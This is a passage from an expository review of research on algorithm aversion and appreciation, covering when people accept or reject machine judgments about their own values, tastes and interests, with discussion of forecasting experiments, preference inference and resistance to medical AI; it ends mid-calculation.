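# When people accept or reject machine judgments about their own values and interests

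## What it means to accept a machine's judgment about oneself

Many computer systems now make judgments about their users. Streaming services estimate which films a subscriber will enjoy, shops estimate what a customer will want next, and chatbots advise people on whether to leave a job or a partner. Psychologists, marketing researchers and computer scientists have run experiments on when people accept or reject such judgments. Two terms recur in this research. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting or discounting a machine's advice when the same person would take that advice from a human, or when it is better than what the person chooses instead. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving the same advice more weight when it is presented as coming from a machine than when it is presented as coming from a human.

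People already regularly ask chatbots for advice about their own lives. The AI company Anthropic sampled about 639,000 conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Career questions made up 26% of these, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*.

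A user with a steady job and an offer from a startup might ask a chatbot which to choose. The chatbot might reply, "The company will probably run out of money within two years. You would find the work stressful. You value security more than you admit. Turning down the offer is the better choice for you."

### Forecasts, tastes and values

The sentence about the company's money is a forecast about the world. In two years anyone can check whether the company still exists, and the answer does not depend on what the user thinks of the advice. Forecasts of exam results or tomorrow's weather can be checked in the same way.

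A judgment about whether this user would find the work stressful is a prediction of what a person will like or dislike. The user can test it by taking the job, but other people have to rely on the user's report. A user who follows the advice not to take the job never finds out whether the prediction was right.

The remaining two sentences are claims about the user's values and interests. A person's values are what they hold to be important in life, and their interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it. These can differ. For example, someone with large debts and poor health may prize adventure above everything and still be better off in a steady job. No later event will show everyone whether such a claim was true. If the user takes the job and has a miserable year, that supports the prediction about stress, but a person who values achievement may think the year was worth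 it. The user's own word is evidence about their values, and probably the best there is. But the phrase "more than you admit" implies that the user may deny the claim, so a user who denies it may be correcting a mistake or may be responding as one would expect if the claim were true.

Real advice combines all of this. The user might turn the job down only because of the forecast about money, and an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the user also accepted the claim about security. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses dilemmas of this type, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, which sets self-direction against security. The paper notes that the same value can motivate different actions, that one action can reflect several values, and that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer.

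### Clinical and statistical prediction

The argument for listening to machines began with predictions about people. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) trace it to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were good or bad signs for success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists who gave their own opinions were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed and markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

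In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reviewing about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas. He called it *clinical* prediction when a professional weighs the information mentally, and *statistical* prediction when a formula combines it. Once one faulty analysis was corrected, the formula did at least as well as the professional in every study. The book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians and led to decades of further comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results on human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

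Of the 136 studies behind that average, 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. Grove and Meehl count a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. They also note that in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, which makes the formula's record look stronger.

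The 136 studies are good evidence for trusting formulas when their predictions can be checked against correct answers. Typical outcomes were college grades, parole violations and treatment results, all of which a third party can record. Some studies concerned diagnosis or personality description, where the correct answer is itself partly a matter of judgment. But the method always requires correct answers to compare with the predictions, and nobody has them for a claim like "you value security more than you admit." The formulas' advantage may well extend to claims of that kind, but these studies do not establish that it does.

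### How machines infer what a person wants

An inferred preference is a machine's estimate of what a person wants, based on data such as the person's ratings and choices. Ratings are the most direct, since the user states how good a film or a meal was, but many users rarely give them. Choices are far more plentiful. For example, a social media company records which posts a user has opened or liked, trains a model to predict which new posts the user will engage with, and ranks the feed by that prediction.

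Questionnaires are designed to measure values directly. Park and colleagues used the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which each item describes a person and respondents rate how similar they are to that person on a six-point scale. The researchers compared each respondent's scores on the two values at stake in a dilemma. For example, if a respondent scored higher on security than on self-direction, the researchers treated staying in the stable job as the option that the respondent's values favoured. They used the scores to construct advice, not to predict what the respondent would do. That caution seems right, because it is a large step from ranking security higher in general to concluding that one should stay in a particular job.

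Conversation is the newest source of evidence for machine judgments about a person's values. If a user describes an exciting offer but returns to the rent three times, a language model has some reason to infer that the user values security, though the rent may come up only because it is high.

All these methods share a difficulty that *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a submarine. The commander cannot see the surrounding water and has only the time that sound takes to return. The crew can work out from this what objects are nearby because physics explains how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Similarly, the designer of a system often wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on the behaviour that this state caused together with habit, fatigue and temptation. An inversion problem is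 any task in which the goal involves a mental state that the data do not directly measure, so that someone has to infer it from behaviour.

Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has decided to keep a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones, then more of them. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than he or she wants to.

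More click data would not show whether people are glad they opened a post. Suppose two people each open eight out of ten celebrity gossip posts, one with pleasure and the other with regret. A model that gives both an 80% chance of opening the next one is accurate for both, and it fills both feeds with gossip. To tell the two people apart, the designer needs either a different kind of evidence or some account of how pleasure and compulsion lead to clicks.

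Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues report an audit of Facebook. In both the United States and India, the Feed algorithm ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, even after the auditors allowed for how interested users were in the content. When the auditors asked users which posts they would like to see, the users seemed to value both groups of friends equally. The proposed explanation is that people scroll almost automatically and the algorithm learned from those automatic reactions. Two findings support this. The algorithm that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure in a laboratory version of the task seemed to increase the bias. Still, people may tell a researcher that they value all their friends equally because that is the respectable answer, and the survey alone cannot rule this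 out.

The paper offers only partial remedies. A company can compare quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as reading an article to the end, and look more closely where the two diverge. It can also survey a small sample of users and apply what it learns to similar users. Both remedies give more weight to deliberate choices than to impulsive ones, which reflects a decision about what counts as a preference. The paper openly defines "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Someone who thinks impulses sometimes reveal more about a person than considered answers do would want to infer preferences from the data differently.

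So a system could correctly predict that the user with the job offer will refuse it and still be wrong about why. A history of declined offers could reflect a love of security, low confidence, or a run of bad offers.

### How experiments measure acceptance

"Acceptance" can mean several things, and experiments differ in which one they record. The difference matters a good deal. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on consumers and argue that measured resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

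The simplest measure is a trust rating. In *Algorithm Aversion*, which argued from experiments that people turn away from a model after seeing it err, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to rate their confidence in a statistical model from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). Such ratings are easy to collect and apply to any kind of judgment, including one about values. But trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* why it can't stand in for reliance, which is a behavior. A person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or may highly trust a system that happens to agree with them without having assessed its advice.

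A choice between advisers comes closer to behaviour. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants forecast how well business school students had done, and let them decide whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten rounds, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. With money at stake the answer means something. It is all or nothing, however, and it mixes two attitudes. Somebody who prefers his or her own forecast may distrust the model or may simply be overconfident. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, therefore compare a machine adviser with a human adviser, and for most of their experiments they use a finer measure, the weight of advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate:

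weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one task, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 pounds and settles on 153. The participant has moved 10 of a possible 20 pounds, so the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the participant adopted it completely. Everyone saw the same advice, which was a pound off the true weight of 164, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. Any difference in the average weight of advice between the two groups therefore comes from the label.

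Giving a machine's advice a low weight doesn't prove aversion to machines, because people discount advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found an average weight of 0.39, though signs of publication bias suggest the real figure is somewhat lower. The standard benchmark is 0.5, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than one alone.

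This formula is hard to apply to values, partly because it needs numbers and there is no midpoint between taking a job and turning it down. A researcher could ask the user to rate the importance of security from 0 to 100. If the user first answers 40, learns that the machine's estimate is 80 and then answers 60, the formula gives 0.5 again, but it doesn't show what changed. The person in the photograph weighs 164 pounds whatever anyone guesses, whereas the machine's estimate may lead the user to care more about security. The user may also have learned something about himself or herself, or may just be using the scale differently.

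The benchmark of giving equal weight (0.5) to the machine's judgment and one's own fails too, because without a correct answer to compare against, nobody can say whether 0.5 is too much deference or too little. The case for averaging also assumes independent estimates, but when a machine infers someone's values from that person's own answers, its estimate partly repeats those answers.

Two technical gaps also become more serious when the advice is a claim about the user. Researchers usually score a move away from the advice as zero, so a user who resents the claim and insists that they love risk gets the same score as one who ignores it. The formula also has no value when the user's first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treated such observations as missing, but they made up only 0.67% of its data. With claims about the self,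 this would exclude every case in which the machine's estimate matches what the user already believes, which should happen often if the system is well informed.

Studies of personal advice therefore tend to need another measure, self-reported following, in which researchers later ask people what they did. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with the chatbot GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. Unlike a guessing task, this measure covers decisions in people's own lives. But it depends on their memory and on what they count as following advice, and some of them might have done the same thing without the advice. Conversation records can't easily verify these reports because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026)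 points out, they document what users write next but leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. For example, a user may tell the chatbot they will turn down a job and then accept it.

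## The view that people abandon machines after seeing them err

One explanation of algorithm aversion is that people who see a machine make mistakes lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person who made the same mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug off the mistake if they had chosen the route themselves, but many would hesitate to use a GPS device again if it had chosen the route.

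Supporters of this view consider the pattern harmful because every forecaster makes mistakes. If people forgive an admissions committee for misjudging an applicant but do not forgive an algorithm, they will return to the committee even when the algorithm misjudges fewer applicants. The view also explains why people tolerate some algorithms, which a general dislike of machines would not explain. Patients, for example, rarely see the errors of a program their doctor consults, so they have little reason to turn against it.

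### The admissions experiments

In the first of the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read application data from real business school students and predicted each student's percentile rank in the class on a combined measure of grades, classmates' respect and career success. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model using the same kinds of data from hundreds of past students.

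The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 unpaid practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, along with the true results. A third group made forecasts and saw the model's, and the control group had no practice. Everyone then chose between their own forecasts and the model's for the ten paid rounds.

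The table shows the results, along with those of a later study in which participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The shares come from *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, which recalculate the published results from the original data. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model (admissions) | Confidence in the model (admissions) | Confidence in themselves (admissions) | Chose the model (airlines) |
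|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% (59 of 91) | 3.04 | 2.70 | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Only their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 3.17 | 2.47 | 60% (157 of 261) |
| Only the model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 2.49 | 2.60 | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 2.63 | 2.66 | 42% (106 of 255) |

Nearly two thirds of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. Choosing their own forecasts cost people money, since the model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38.

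The model had a much larger advantage in the airline task, where participants' errors were almost twice the size of the model's. Seeing the model perform still reduced the share of participants who chose it, but by less than in the admissions task. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this study twice, with 410 and then 1,036 people recruited online, to rule out chance after some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

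Another study replaced the participants' own forecasts with those of a stranger who had taken part earlier. People who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own work cannot fully explain the avoidance. It may explain some of it, because people seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and most still avoided the model under three rules for calculating their pay.

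Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, but not in the smaller airline study.

Lost confidence in the model seems to explain only part of the effect. In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the model's forecasts lowered their confidence ratings for the model. Seeing the human's forecasts clearly lowered ratings for the human in only one study, which used a stranger's forecasts. But after watching the model, people were on average about equally confident in both forecasters, and most of those who were equally confident chose the human. So people also seem to treat human judgment as the default and to need a reason to leave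 it.

In these experiments, the people who had not seen the model err preferred it, as Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) point out in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. Later writers have nonetheless cited the experiments as evidence of a general preference for human judgment. The term "algorithm aversion" has also widened since 2015. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) include "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about which forecaster is better. The 2015 experiments provide little support for aversion in that sense.

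In the admissions study, watching the model made people's beliefs about it more accurate but their choices worse. People who had seen neither forecaster guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The model's average earnings, at a dollar per hit over ten forecasts, imply a true rate of about 18%. The participants' mistake was to keep overrating themselves. Their own hit rate was about 14%, but even those who had practised without seeing the model put it at 27%.

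### Why a machine's mistakes might count for more

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. One comes from work on automated aids, such as devices that help an operator detect a target. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the finding that operators often underuse these aids and at other times rely on them too much. In three experiments published the following year, nearly 275 students performed a visual detection task. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to neglect help from a machine than from a person. To reconcile the two results, the researchers assumed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a mental picture of machines as nearly flawless that makes any error stand out.

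That schema was inferred from the mismatch between what people said and what they did. In the airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues checked it more directly by asking participants how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right. People who had seen neither forecaster expected about 30 from the model, which managed 6. They were far too optimistic, but they did not expect perfection. They were also too optimistic about themselves, expecting about 17 when the true figure was 2. Experience cut both estimates roughly in half, so on this measure people revised their view of the machine no more sharply, in proportion, than their view of themselves.

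In the smaller airline study, people who had seen only the model's forecasts did not seem shocked by its performance either. They rated it against their expectations at 2.99 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). These answers make it hard to believe that the effect comes mostly from people losing a belief that machines are perfect, though inflated expectations may well contribute.

Another possible reason is that people think a machine, unlike a person, cannot learn from its mistakes. An algorithm that errs may therefore look broken. Participants in the 2015 studies rated humans above the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich and colleagues tested this explanation in seven preregistered studies, most of them on matters people consider subjective.

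In one of these studies, participants read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had evaluated people's personality traits and been right 80% of the time. They trusted the psychologist more than the algorithm (4.99 against 4.62 on a seven-point scale) and thought the psychologist much better able to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48). In the next study, some participants instead read that accuracy had risen over the year from 60% to 70% to 80%. This raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 and left trust in the psychologist unchanged, so the gap between the two disappeared.

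Reich and colleagues then asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist and an algorithm to evaluate another participant's personality, with a possible bonus for choosing the accurate one. When they knew nothing about the algorithm, 27% chose it. When they read that it was right 80% of the time, 51% chose it, and when they read that it had improved to that level, 66% did. Changing the name had a similar effect when participants could either judge the quality of a piece of art themselves or leave the judgment to a machine. In that task, 44% left it to an "algorithm" and 67% left it to a "machine learning algorithm."

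These results support the idea that beliefs about learning affect trust. They are weaker evidence about the effect of seeing errors, because nobody in these studies watched a machine make a mistake. Participants only read a summary, and the algorithm became more popular when the summary reported errors in one case out of five. An 80% success rate is probably better than many people would have guessed for a personality test. The low starting point of 27% also counts against the view, since most people who knew nothing about the personality algorithm did not choose it, even though most people who knew nothing about the admissions model chose that one. Something other than past errors must have put them off, and the subject matter is an obvious possibility.

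In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that each additional unit of error matters less to people than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts off by 10 and 12.

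Somebody who feels this way will take risks for the chance of a perfect answer. Suppose a model's forecasts are always off by 4 points, while a person's forecasts are exactly right half the time and off by 10 points the other half. The model is better on average, with an error of 4 against 5. Now suppose that the displeasure an error causes grows with its square root, which is one simple way to represent diminishing sensitivity:

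displeasure with the model = √4 = 2

displeasure with the person = ½ × √0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58

The person's forecasts now look more attractive, even though they are worse on average.

To test this, Dietvorst and Bharti gave people forecasting tasks with different amounts of built-in uncertainty, as Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* recounts. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. Greater uncertainty made a perfect forecast less likely for the algorithm and for everyone else, yet people became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty rose. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be exactly right. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) adds 16 studies in which people cared more about being right than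 about keeping their average error small.

This explanation partly competes with the others because it does not require a double standard. A person who applied the same square-root rule to everyone would reject a steady machine and might accept an erratic one. Nor do people need to have seen the machine err; they only need to believe that it will seldom be exactly right. The explanation doesn't fit the larger airline study well, because participants in all four groups thought the model more likely than themselves to give a perfect prediction, yet those who had seen it perform still tended to reject it. Diminishing sensitivity probably matters most where outcomes are very hard to predict.

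Related work suggests that people hold machines to a standard they do not apply to themselves. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, then kept to human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this as people asking whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the alternative.

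### Letting people adjust the model

People who reject a machine because they can't intervene when it seems wrong might accept it if they had a little control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by asking 288 people to predict high school students' results on a mathematics test. They told everyone that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share of participants who chose to use the model was 32% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

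The amount of control hardly mattered. In a further study, 71% of participants chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2, compared with 47% when they could not adjust them at all. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average, so in effect they accepted the model's judgment. They also made smaller errors than people who could not adjust the forecasts, because more of them used the model.

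In another experiment, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged in the first round, while others could adjust them. After learning how large the errors had been, the participants who could not adjust the forecasts became less satisfied and less confident, while the others did not. In the next round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely on the model entirely, compared with 12% of those who had not. This suggests that people's reaction to errors depends on whether they helped produce the forecast, since a person who has adjusted a forecast shares the blame for it.

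### Replications

Independent replications support the remedy more strongly than the error effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered study with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they could not adjust them. Charts showing how the model worked made little difference (64% with charts, 60% without), though the sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

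Recalculations of the error effect in the admissions and airline studies confirm the original arithmetic, but they use data from the same participants. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the effect themselves with two tasks and two kinds of participants. It ranged from a drop of about 40 percentage points in the admissions study to about 15 in the larger airline study.

Other results suggest that this effect has limits. In a call centre forecasting task that Reich and colleagues describe, people relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve, so seeing a machine's imperfections does not always put people off. In another experiment, a language model's earlier bad advice did not reduce its influence. People may respond differently to a chatbot than to a statistical model because a chatbot gives reasons with its answers and users can argue with it. The safest conclusion is that seeing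 errors can sharply reduce people's use of a forecasting model, but it is uncertain how far this extends to other machines.

### What counts as an error about oneself

In the forecasting experiments, the researchers showed participants the true answer after each practice forecast. Nobody does this for judgments about a person's tastes and values, so the view's prediction depends on whether the person can notice the machine's mistakes.

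The view applies most easily to bad film recommendations, which Reich and colleagues mention, along with bad romantic matches, as typical errors in subjective matters. A viewer knows within an hour that a film is dull, needs no one else to confirm it, and may have the same experience several times a month. The view therefore predicts that people will lose confidence in the service quickly, and more quickly than they would in a friend whose suggestions failed equally often. Diminishing sensitivity supports the same prediction. Because taste is hard to predict, a viewer may prefer a friend who occasionally suggests a perfect film to a service whose suggestions are usually acceptable.

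The effect may be weaker for film recommendations than in the admissions study. A viewer can blame a bad evening on being tired, and can skip one suggestion without giving up the service. The viewer also never learns about the good films the service failed to suggest, so some of its mistakes stay hidden. The closest experiments, on dating and art, had people read success rates rather than experience disappointments themselves.

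People get much less feedback on predictions about larger choices. Suppose the chatbot tells the user with a steady job that work at a startup would be stressful. If the user turns down the offer, they can't find out whether the prediction was wrong. If they accept and enjoy the work, they see a single error, months later, when they may no longer be thinking about the chatbot. If the view is right, the user's initial confidence will mostly survive in either case, so a machine could be wrong about careers far more often than about films and lose less trust for it.

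A claim about a user's values, such as "you value security more than you admit," may never be tested, but the user immediately senses whether it sounds right. If they treat that feeling as the correct answer, they will count a true claim that clashes with their self-image as an error and a false but agreeable one as a success. The view then predicts that people will abandon a machine that tells them unwelcome truths and keep one that is wrong in ways they like. The experiments did not test this prediction, since their participants always had an outside result to compare with the forecast.

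Users may also disagree about how wrong a claim about their values is. A forecast can miss by 3 percentiles or by 30, but there is no obvious distance between "you value security most" and "you value adventure most." Dietvorst suggests that people may remember predictions as right, almost right or wrong. If so, a profile that puts someone's second most important value first could damage trust as much as one that reverses the whole ranking.

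Claims about a person's interests raise a different difficulty, because people tend to judge them by what happens next. Suppose the chatbot recommends the startup and the company fails within a year. The advice may have been sensible at the time, but the user is likely to count it as a mistake. If the view is right, the user will hold this against a chatbot more than against a friend who gave the same advice. If the user instead stays in the steady job on the chatbot's advice and is moderately content, nothing reveals that the startup would have been better. A machine should therefore lose less trust when it advises people to leave things as they are than when it advises change, even if the advice is equally poor.

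The remedy, letting users adjust the output, carries over more easily. On this evidence, a system that shows users its estimate of their values and lets them lower "security" a little should keep their confidence better than one with a fixed profile. In the forecasting studies, the researchers could check how adjustments affected accuracy. With values, a correction may fix a real mistake, because the user often knows better, or it may remove something true that the user did not want to hear. The findings on learning raise the same problem. If a chatbot drops its claim about security when the user objects, the user may conclude that it learns from mistakes and trust it more, whether or not the claim was a mistake.

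## The view that people resist machines on subjective and personal matters

In one study by Reich and colleagues, most people chose a psychologist over an unfamiliar algorithm to assess someone's personality. Because the algorithm was unfamiliar, its past errors cannot explain their choice. Another view is that people's willingness to rely on a machine depends on the kind of question. On this view, people will let a machine forecast grades or plan a route, but they want a human for questions of love, taste, health, or right and wrong, and the machine's record does little to change their minds.

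If this view is correct, a user could reject a claim like "you value security more than you admit" even from a chatbot that has never been wrong.

### Perceived subjectivity

Perceived subjectivity is how much people think a question depends on taste, feeling or intuition rather than measurable fact. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants and conclude that people trust algorithms less when a task seems more subjective.

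In one of the experiments, some people rated how much they would trust a qualified human with each of 26 tasks, and others rated how much they would trust an algorithm. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) later gave the same tasks to language models. Their paper, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, lists the tasks by how objective people thought they were. People considered piloting a plane, diagnosing a disease and giving directions among the most objective, and recommending gifts, romantic partners, films and music the least objective.

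People trusted the human more in 77% of the tasks, or about 20 of the 26. Even if all six exceptions were among the 13 most objective tasks, people trusted the human more in at least 7 of those 13. Subjectivity therefore seems to widen a gap that exists for most tasks anyway.

Castelo and colleagues suggest that people think of machines as logical but lacking emotion and intuition, and so expect them to do badly wherever a human would rely on feeling. People did not rank the tasks by whether the answers can be checked. They placed predicting whether an offender will reoffend between writing a news article and composing a song, although court records eventually show whether the prediction was right.

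The researchers also tested this outside the laboratory with four Facebook advertisements, which offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For finance, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, too close to count as a real difference. This result is more convincing than a trust rating because ordinary users were deciding what interested them. But a click shows only interest in an adviser, not whether the user would have followed the advice. Facebook may also have shown the four advertisements to different kinds of people, which could explain some of the gap.

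A few words can change how subjective a task seems. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes another test, which used two advertisements for algorithmic dating advice. More people clicked on the one with an added sentence saying that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best basis for choosing whom to date. However, that sentence also claimed that the method works, which might have attracted clicks even if it didn't make dating seem more objective.

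An experiment on predicting a stock index avoids most of this problem. Castelo and colleagues told some participants that stock prices depend on numerical indicators and told others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, though the task was the same. Other participants first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. For them, the description of the task hardly mattered, and reliance was 0.40 and 0.36. This suggests that people had doubted whether a machine could handle intuition, and that the reading removed much of the doubt.

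These results suggest that more people would probably accept a chatbot's claim about their values if it sounded like a measurement, even if the evidence behind it were the same. For example, a chatbot could replace "you value security more than you admit" with "your security score is 5.2 out of 6."

Castelo and colleagues report that evidence of an algorithm's superior performance is less convincing when a task seems subjective. This supports the view, but their account of familiarity counts against a strong version of it. People who come to use a machine simply because they are used to it can't have had a deep objection to it. Film recommendations are among the most subjective tasks on their list, yet people find Netflix's suggestions convenient. Low stakes may help too, since a bad film wastes only an evening.

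### Medical care and uniqueness neglect

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people resist medical machines. If resistance depended only on how subjective a task seems, people would be expected to welcome these machines, because they consider diagnosis one of the most objective tasks. Participants were less likely to use care from an automated provider than from a comparable human, and they would pay more to switch from a machine to a human than the reverse. The experiments covered prevention, diagnosis and treatment, for conditions ranging from stress to heart disease.

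The proposed explanation is *uniqueness neglect*, the belief that a machine treats a person as an average case and misses what is particular to that person. On this account, patients believe that their bodies and circumstances are unusual, and that a doctor would notice this and adjust while a machine would apply the same rule to everyone. They conclude that the machine's advice could be right for most people but wrong for them, and ask for a doctor.

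Several of the experiments tested this reasoning. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical machines more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, when the machine only supported a doctor's decision, and when participants were considering care for somebody else. The last result is the most revealing, because people who thought machines were simply bad at medicine would have no reason to accept one for another patient. Participants may have cared less about another person's treatment, but that would probably have weakened their preference for a human rather than removed it.

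Other research supports part of this account. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, after weighting to match the US population, 52.9% of Americans chose a human doctor and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the clinic were 27% higher when its description promised attention to the patient's lifestyle, preferences, values and goals. But the description said the clinic's staff would listen to the patient in a 45-minute interview, so some of the appeal may have come from the human contact.

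Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge offer another explanation in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, based on five experiments with 2,699 participants. People find algorithms hard to understand and wrongly believe they understand how doctors reach decisions. A patient could prefer a doctor for this reason without feeling unusual.

### Whether better accuracy outweighs the resistance

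In most of the medical experiments, the human and the machine were equally accurate. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed to three experiments in which the machine was sometimes better. Participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either another human or a machine, on a scale from 1 to 7, where scores above 4 meant that they preferred the second provider. The table shows the average scores when the second provider was a machine.

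| Type of care | Machine somewhat better | Machine much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, and Pezzo and Beckstead calculated that chance was unlikely to explain any of them, though the first was borderline. Accuracy also affected the scores two to three times as much as whether the second provider was a human or a machine. They therefore rejected the original paper's statement that participants resisted medical AI even when it explicitly performed better.

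In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject machines. In their account, being a machine is a disadvantage that people weigh alongside other considerations, and a large enough advantage in accuracy or price can make up for it. They had found that a given advantage in accuracy won less support for a machine than for a human.

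They also pointed to an experiment in which participants chose among providers that differed in type (human or machine), accuracy and price. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for how much each feature mattered. The score for being a machine averaged −29.78, slightly larger in magnitude than the score for accuracy, and price mattered much less. But the standard deviation was 52.23, so a sizable minority probably preferred the machine, all else being equal. Pezzo and Beckstead answered that each participant had judged only 7 of the 18 possible combinations, too few to compare a better machine directly with a worse human.

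The two sides now mostly agree on the central question, and the data support them. People are reluctant to use a provider that is a machine, but in these experiments better accuracy was enough to overcome that reluctance. This contradicts the strong claim that the kind of question determines whether people accept a machine's judgment, however accurate the machine has been. The original paper's wording did invite that stronger reading. In *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, Pezzo and Beckstead note that they knew of more than 25 articles citing the original paper. None mentioned that resistance appeared only when the machine and the human were equally accurate, and a few cited the paper for the opposite claim.

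The same reply concedes that uniqueness neglect could make people discount accuracy figures. Suppose a machine is right for 95% of typical patients and 45% of unusual ones, and that one patient in ten is unusual. A doctor is right 80% of the time for everybody. The machine's overall accuracy is then:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

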